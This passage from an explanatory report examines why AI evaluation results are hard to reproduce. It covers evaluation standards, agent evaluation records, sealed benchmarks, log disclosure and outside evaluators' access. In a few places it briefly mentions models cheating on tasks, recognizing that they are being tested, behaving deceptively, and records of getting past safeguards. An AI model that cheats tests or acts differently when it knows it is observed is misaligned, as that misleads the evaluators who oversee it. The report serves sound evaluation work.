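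A randomized trial with real patients avoids that problem but costs much more. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial of 9,347 patient visits. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without AI. If the correlation between visits to the same officer were 0.05, the 9,347 visits would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones under the survey formula for related questions. The AI itself cost about four cents per patient, or less than $250 for the whole trial.

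The closer these methods come to real use, the more a second team would need in order to repeat them:

| Method | Amount of data | What a second team would need |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA questions | 236 questions | The questions and access to the models |
| Trial with the public | 1,298 people | New participants and the same 2024 models |
| App Store experiment | One run | An Apple account, ten days and an unchanged review process |
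| Symptomate records | 116,890 sessions | The company's logs |

### The case for standard benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the alternatives also have validity problems. METR's second trial used real developers on real projects and still produced an unreliable result. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, but their paper came out in 2026, by which time people had moved on to other models. An evaluator can run a benchmark on the day a model is released and on older models for comparison. METR says that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model would solve 60% of real problems.

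Benchmarks also help explain failures in real use. A poor result with users could be due to the model, the interface or the users. Bean and colleagues could trace the problem to the conversations between users and models only because they had also tested the models alone and found that the models could identify the conditions. Without that test, a developer might have spent money teaching the models more medicine.

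Agreement between benchmarks gives some evidence of what they measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model in which each score depends partly on an underlying ability and partly on features of the particular test. If scores on two maths tests correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 with mathematical ability, and the tests share nothing else, the scores should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. They should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities than with each other. If both predictions hold, it is harder to argue that each test measures only its own features. But tests can share features unrelated to the ability, so two multiple-choice tests might agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice.

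A stronger defence would be evidence that models with higher benchmark scores also help people more. Bean and colleagues tested only three models, too few to estimate that relationship. They paid each participant £2.25 and needed about 330 people per model, so a similar study of 20 models would cost about £15,000 in participant payments, plus the researchers' time.

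## Standards for results that other laboratories can repeat

Governments and standards bodies have started writing rules for AI evaluations. Most of the rules are voluntary, several are still drafts, and the most detailed procedure does not cover agents.

### What the documents ask for and whom they bind

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on March 31, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version as of early December.

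The international network that ran the joint tests reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes. The network published its full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and adds advice for independent evaluators, but it has no legal force either.

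Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3), signatories have to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have both internal and external validity. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. To repeat an evaluation, a second laboratory also needs access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

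ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, have defined terms such as reliability and robustness. In 2025, NIST outlined a general standard for testing AI that would fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. But no standard in force from ISO/IEC, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, or the industry consortium MLCommons appears to specify how two laboratories should get matching scores for the same language model.

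| Document | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmarks |
| The network's best practice document | Voluntary, July 2026 | Automated tests of ability by independent evaluators |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Optional to sign, but helps signatories show compliance with the AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
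| NIST AI 200-2 | Voluntary, draft of August 2026 | Custom assessments of AI systems, including agents |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Voluntary, draft of November 2026 | Studies of how much AI helps people |

NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. A hospital and a bank can each use it to design a test that suits their work. This flexibility may improve validity, but two organizations that follow the same method can produce tests whose results aren't comparable.

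The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that also appears in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

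Uplift studies are harder to repeat than benchmarks because a second laboratory has to recruit new people. If 30% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, a study needs about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A later study may also find less uplift from the same model if ordinary search engines have added AI answers, because the comparison group then has some AI help too.

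### The network's procedure

The network sets out its advice in the order an evaluator would work:

1. **Objective.** Evaluators write down why they are testing, which ability they want to measure and what they are leaving out. They then check whether the benchmark suits that purpose, if possible by reading some of the questions.
2. **Separate data.** They divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap. Two to five questions are for first experiments, 70–80% are for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% are for the final score.
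3. **Settings.** They record the temperature, reasoning effort, number of attempts and provider, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They also record the settings they tried and rejected.
4. **Code.** They number each version of the evaluation, so that readers can trace a result to the exact code that produced it.
5. **Logs.** They start with small trial runs. They keep all inputs and outputs, including the model grader's, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final.
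6. **Uncertainty.** They report standard errors or confidence intervals, and check for cheating, server faults and signs that the model recognized the test.

A common reason results don't repeat is that the evaluator used the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 3.7 points above the true average. If the evaluator publishes that score, a second laboratory using the same prompt will typically score about 3.7 points lower. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this bias.

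Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the final test, the margin of error for a model that scores 77% doubles from about 6 points to 12. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set. If the benchmark is small, it may be better to tune on a different benchmark of the same kind and use every question in the small one for the final score.

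To find out whether a provider is running a model badly, the network recommends comparing results on the first, exploratory set with the developer's published scores. This check needs more data than the network's rule of thumb provides. With five questions and a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error is 19 points, so the check would catch a server that returns empty answers but not one that lowers the score by 10 points.

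Checking whether confidence intervals overlap isn't a reliable way to compare two models that answer the same questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published for the network, gives the example of two models that get 83 and 87 questions right out of 100. It says there may be no statistical reason to believe that one is better, because their intervals overlap. That is correct for these scores. Scores of 83 and 91 also have overlapping intervals, but if the better model was right on nine questions that the other missed, and wrong on only one that the other got right, a difference this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

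The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Under preregistration, evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most attractive result. The network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. Saving settings, versions and logs is a good candidate because it costs much less than repeated runs and nobody can do it later.

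The procedure covers only existing, automated tests, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out building new benchmarks, interpreting results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. The most important omission is agents. The network says that many of its practices apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments they run in. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and two research papers for those questions. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026) also describes many existing evaluation practices as unsuitable for agents.

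### A record for an agent evaluation

The table below shows what a record for an agent might contain. In this invented evaluation, a laboratory tests one agent five times on each of 100 bug-fixing tasks.

| Field | Example entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the agent fixes bugs in Python projects without help | Readers apply the score to other kinds of work |
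| Evaluator's interests | The developer gave free access and had no say over the report | Readers miss a conflict of interest |
| Model | Full version name, tested November 3–5, 2026 | The provider changes the model but keeps the name |
| Provider | The developer's own servers | Another host compresses the model or cuts off its answers |
| Inference settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, up to 64,000 tokens per step | Another laboratory's software uses different defaults |
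| Safeguards | On | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Tasks | Benchmark version 2.1, names of the 100 tasks, reasons for leaving out three others | Two laboratories test different tasks |
| Environment | Digest of the software image, no internet access | The software changes under the same label, or the agent looks up the answer |
| Scaffold | Exact code version, system prompt, tools and retry rules | A better scaffold looks like a better model |
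| Budget | 5 million tokens or two hours per attempt, with failure at the limit | A low limit looks like a lack of ability |
| Attempts | Five per task, environment reset each time, score is the average | One laboratory reports the average and another reports pass@5 |
| Grading | The benchmark's own tests, plus a human check of 50 passes | The tests accept bad work |
| Technical faults | Up to three retries, after which 4 of 500 attempts still failed | Server errors count against the model |
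| Cheating | Written definition, names of the reviewers, 6 of 500 attempts marked as failures | Laboratories treat the same behaviour differently |
| Tuning | 12 prompts tried on 40 other tasks | A lucky prompt inflates the score |
| Results | 62%, 95% interval 54–70%, result of every attempt, full logs | Nobody can find the cause of a disagreement |

Suppose a second laboratory follows this record and gets 54%, which is at the edge of the published interval. That interval is not the right test of whether the two results differ by chance, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both laboratories used the same 100. If only the attempts vary, the standard error of the difference could be about 1.7 points in this example, and a gap of 8 points would almost certainly have a cause other than chance.

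The results of individual attempts can help to find the cause of a gap between two laboratories' scores. Suppose the second laboratory scores 8 points lower over 500 attempts. If ten tasks went from passing four times out of five to always failing, they would account for the whole gap, and the laboratory should check those tasks' environments for a missing program. A small loss on most tasks would point to the model, its provider or the scaffold. The laboratory should also compare the number of technical faults. If 40 more of its attempts timed out, and all of those would otherwise have succeeded, the timeouts would explain the whole gap.

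No record makes a result repeatable if the provider has withdrawn the model. Filling in 16 fields by hand also takes time, but the test software already contains many of the values, and a shared format such as Every Eval Ever allows entries to be transferred between programs.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes recording more about the evaluators, including who they are, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Most of the evaluation reports it examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

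### One set-up for all models, or the best for each

People who want a fixed set-up argue that scores are comparable only if every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and budget. Otherwise, a company can spend weeks tuning its own model and an hour on a rival's, then publish the two scores side by side. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that scores cited together are rarely comparable, and proposes that independent auditors do the measuring instead of the companies. A fixed set-up is also the easiest for a second laboratory to copy.

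The argument against a fixed set-up is that none suits all models equally. A prompt or scaffold that helps one model can handicap another, so the set-up can favour whichever model its designers used. In tests for dangerous abilities, a standard prompt could also give false reassurance, because an attacker would look for the prompt that works best.

The network recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way and decide how strictly to standardize prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't cover how much effort to put into tuning each model. Evaluators could fix that effort instead of the prompt, for example by allowing 20 hours and $500 per model on the same tuning tasks. A second laboratory would then repeat the search for a good prompt and might find a different one, so the results would also show how much a score depends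 on who did the tuning.

Suppose two laboratories each tune their own set-up for the same model and get 55% and 63% on a test of hacking skills. If neither made an error and the gap is too large to be chance, the higher score matters more for safety, because it shows what the model can do with a good set-up. A company choosing between models for its own staff would learn more from a fixed set-up close to the one its staff will use. Tuning is therefore most justified for estimating the upper limit of what a model could do, and a fixed set-up for ranking models and tracking trends.

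### Open or sealed questions

When a benchmark's questions are public, anyone can rerun the test and look for mistakes in it. Outside researchers found the faulty answer keys in τ-bench and the broken websites in OSWorld because they could read the tasks. If 5% of a private benchmark's answers are wrong, only its owners can find out.

Supporters of sealed tests reply that a repeatable score is worthless if the model has memorized the answers. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so in its view evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree on how much to withhold.

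NIST has started its own sealed programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral place where some participants contribute private datasets and others submit models for testing. It launched in July with three tests and results from one model, but NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. A public leaderboard will show each model's scores and their uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

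AITE uses the same data and scoring for every model, which removes many of the differences between laboratories. But as long as only NIST holds the data, NIST can show that its results are repeatable, but not that other laboratories can reproduce them. An error in the software could affect every model's score, and no other laboratory could find it by running the test independently.

Sealed questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator who sends them to a model on its developer's servers gives the developer every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly, and explores cryptography and secure hardware as ways to protect both sides. AITE instead has developers submit their models, and NIST handles both models and data under US government rules for sensitive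 but unclassified information. Companies may still hesitate to hand over their most valuable models.

Publishing some of a benchmark's questions and sealing the rest keeps some of the advantages of both open and sealed benchmarks. Suppose the owners of a 1,000-question benchmark publish 200 questions chosen at random and seal the other 800. A model scores 88% on the open part and 80% on the sealed part. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the possibility that the random selection produced an easier open part. The model has probably trained on the open questions or similar ones. A second laboratory that reproduces the 88% has some reason to trust the owners' software, though it can't check the sealed answer keys. The owners could publish sealed questions when they retire them, so others could check the old results.

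### Full logs or protected information

Researchers who want evaluators to publish full logs argue that a score doesn't show how an agent succeeded or failed. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton University researchers who conducted the reliability study describe using a language model to check τ-bench logs for broken rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The NIST draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the researchers want it to be a prerequisite for any serious safety evaluation of agents.

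Some logs would be dangerous to publish. Readers could use a record of successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards to repeat them, and logs of tests involving weapons or cyberattacks can contain hazardous details even when the model fails. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep logs secret, because a rival could use detailed transcripts to train its own model.

ISED makes openness the default but suggests three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the problem. Under this system, only laboratories in the trusted group can fully repeat a hazardous test. Everyone else has to rely on them, so it matters who gets into the group and whether its members repeat each other's work.

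Secrecy about the evaluation process is harder to justify than secrecy about dangerous content, because evaluators could name themselves and publish their criteria without revealing how to build a weapon. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes a reported White House framework for evaluating frontier models under which the criteria, trusted partners and covered companies would all stay secret. Independent scholars could not verify such a process.

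Evaluators can also publish more than a single score without releasing any hazardous text. A table that gives each task a code number and lists the result of every attempt lets others recalculate the error bars and compare two models on the same tasks. If evaluators publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed logs, a trusted laboratory that later receives the logs can confirm that nobody has changed them since the hash was published. Neither step would let outsiders judge whether the grading was right.

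### What outside evaluators may see

Records and logs are of little use to a laboratory that can't test the model properly. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model, which makes their tests less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing this late misses risks from a company's internal use of an unreleased model, and that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. It proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is preparing to do the work itself.

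In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose their methods and the access they had, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask each company to admit several evaluation organizations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

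OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

More access won't by itself make findings reproducible. An embedded evaluator may see internal models and records that no other laboratory can get. If a company has four assessors and each studies a different risk, nobody repeats anyone else's work. To learn how much their results depend on the evaluator, at least two of them would have to run the same test separately. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the broader problem of how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised.

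*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's science and independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, and argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company under test, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report.

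Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented case, which shows how bias could arise but is not evidence that it has changed a particular result. The possibility still matters for reproducibility, because evaluators who all depend on the same company for access might agree with each other and share the same bias. Their agreement would be more convincing if at least one of them did not depend on that company.

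### What critics of the NIST draft wanted

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. The draft presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers would require several runs, plus tests with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate technical faults. They also want agents to report how confident they are, so that evaluators can check whether low confidence predicts failure. Measuring confidence makes benchmark errors more harmful, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

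These additions would be expensive. An evaluator who made five normal runs and five with each of the three kinds of change would need 20 runs for every model. A smaller evaluator might do better to run the extra tests on a random sample of tasks than to skip those tests.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups were more concerned about what evaluators choose to measure. They concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most serious harms if its objectives don't include them. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas depending on their race. The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for discrimination and stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and employment, with monitoring after release.

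The housing test also had the kind of practical problems that reproducibility standards are meant to prevent. When people checked the raw data, they found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The groups want evaluators to plan for what happens when a model grader is withdrawn.

### Whether standards improve agreement

Nobody appears to have counted how many evaluators follow the NIST draft or the network's document. The audits that found missing prompts, settings and platforms show why standards might help. But they mostly examined work from before these documents existed, so they don't show whether evaluators ignore the documents.

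There also appears to be no study showing that a written standard brought laboratories' results closer together. The nearest evidence is the 2024 joint test, but the institutes in that test brought their GSM8K scores closer together by debugging jointly. A written standard might not have the same effect on laboratories that never talk to each other.

In the NIST report *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) suggests tracing how the resources put into a standard lead to activities, outputs and finally outcomes such as greater trust. For reproducibility, the relevant outcome is the spread of results between laboratories. Researchers could give some laboratories a standard and others only the benchmark's original paper, then compare the spread in each group. With five laboratories in each group, one group's standard deviation would have to be about three times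 the other's before chance became an unlikely explanation. With ten in each group, it would have to be about twice the other's.
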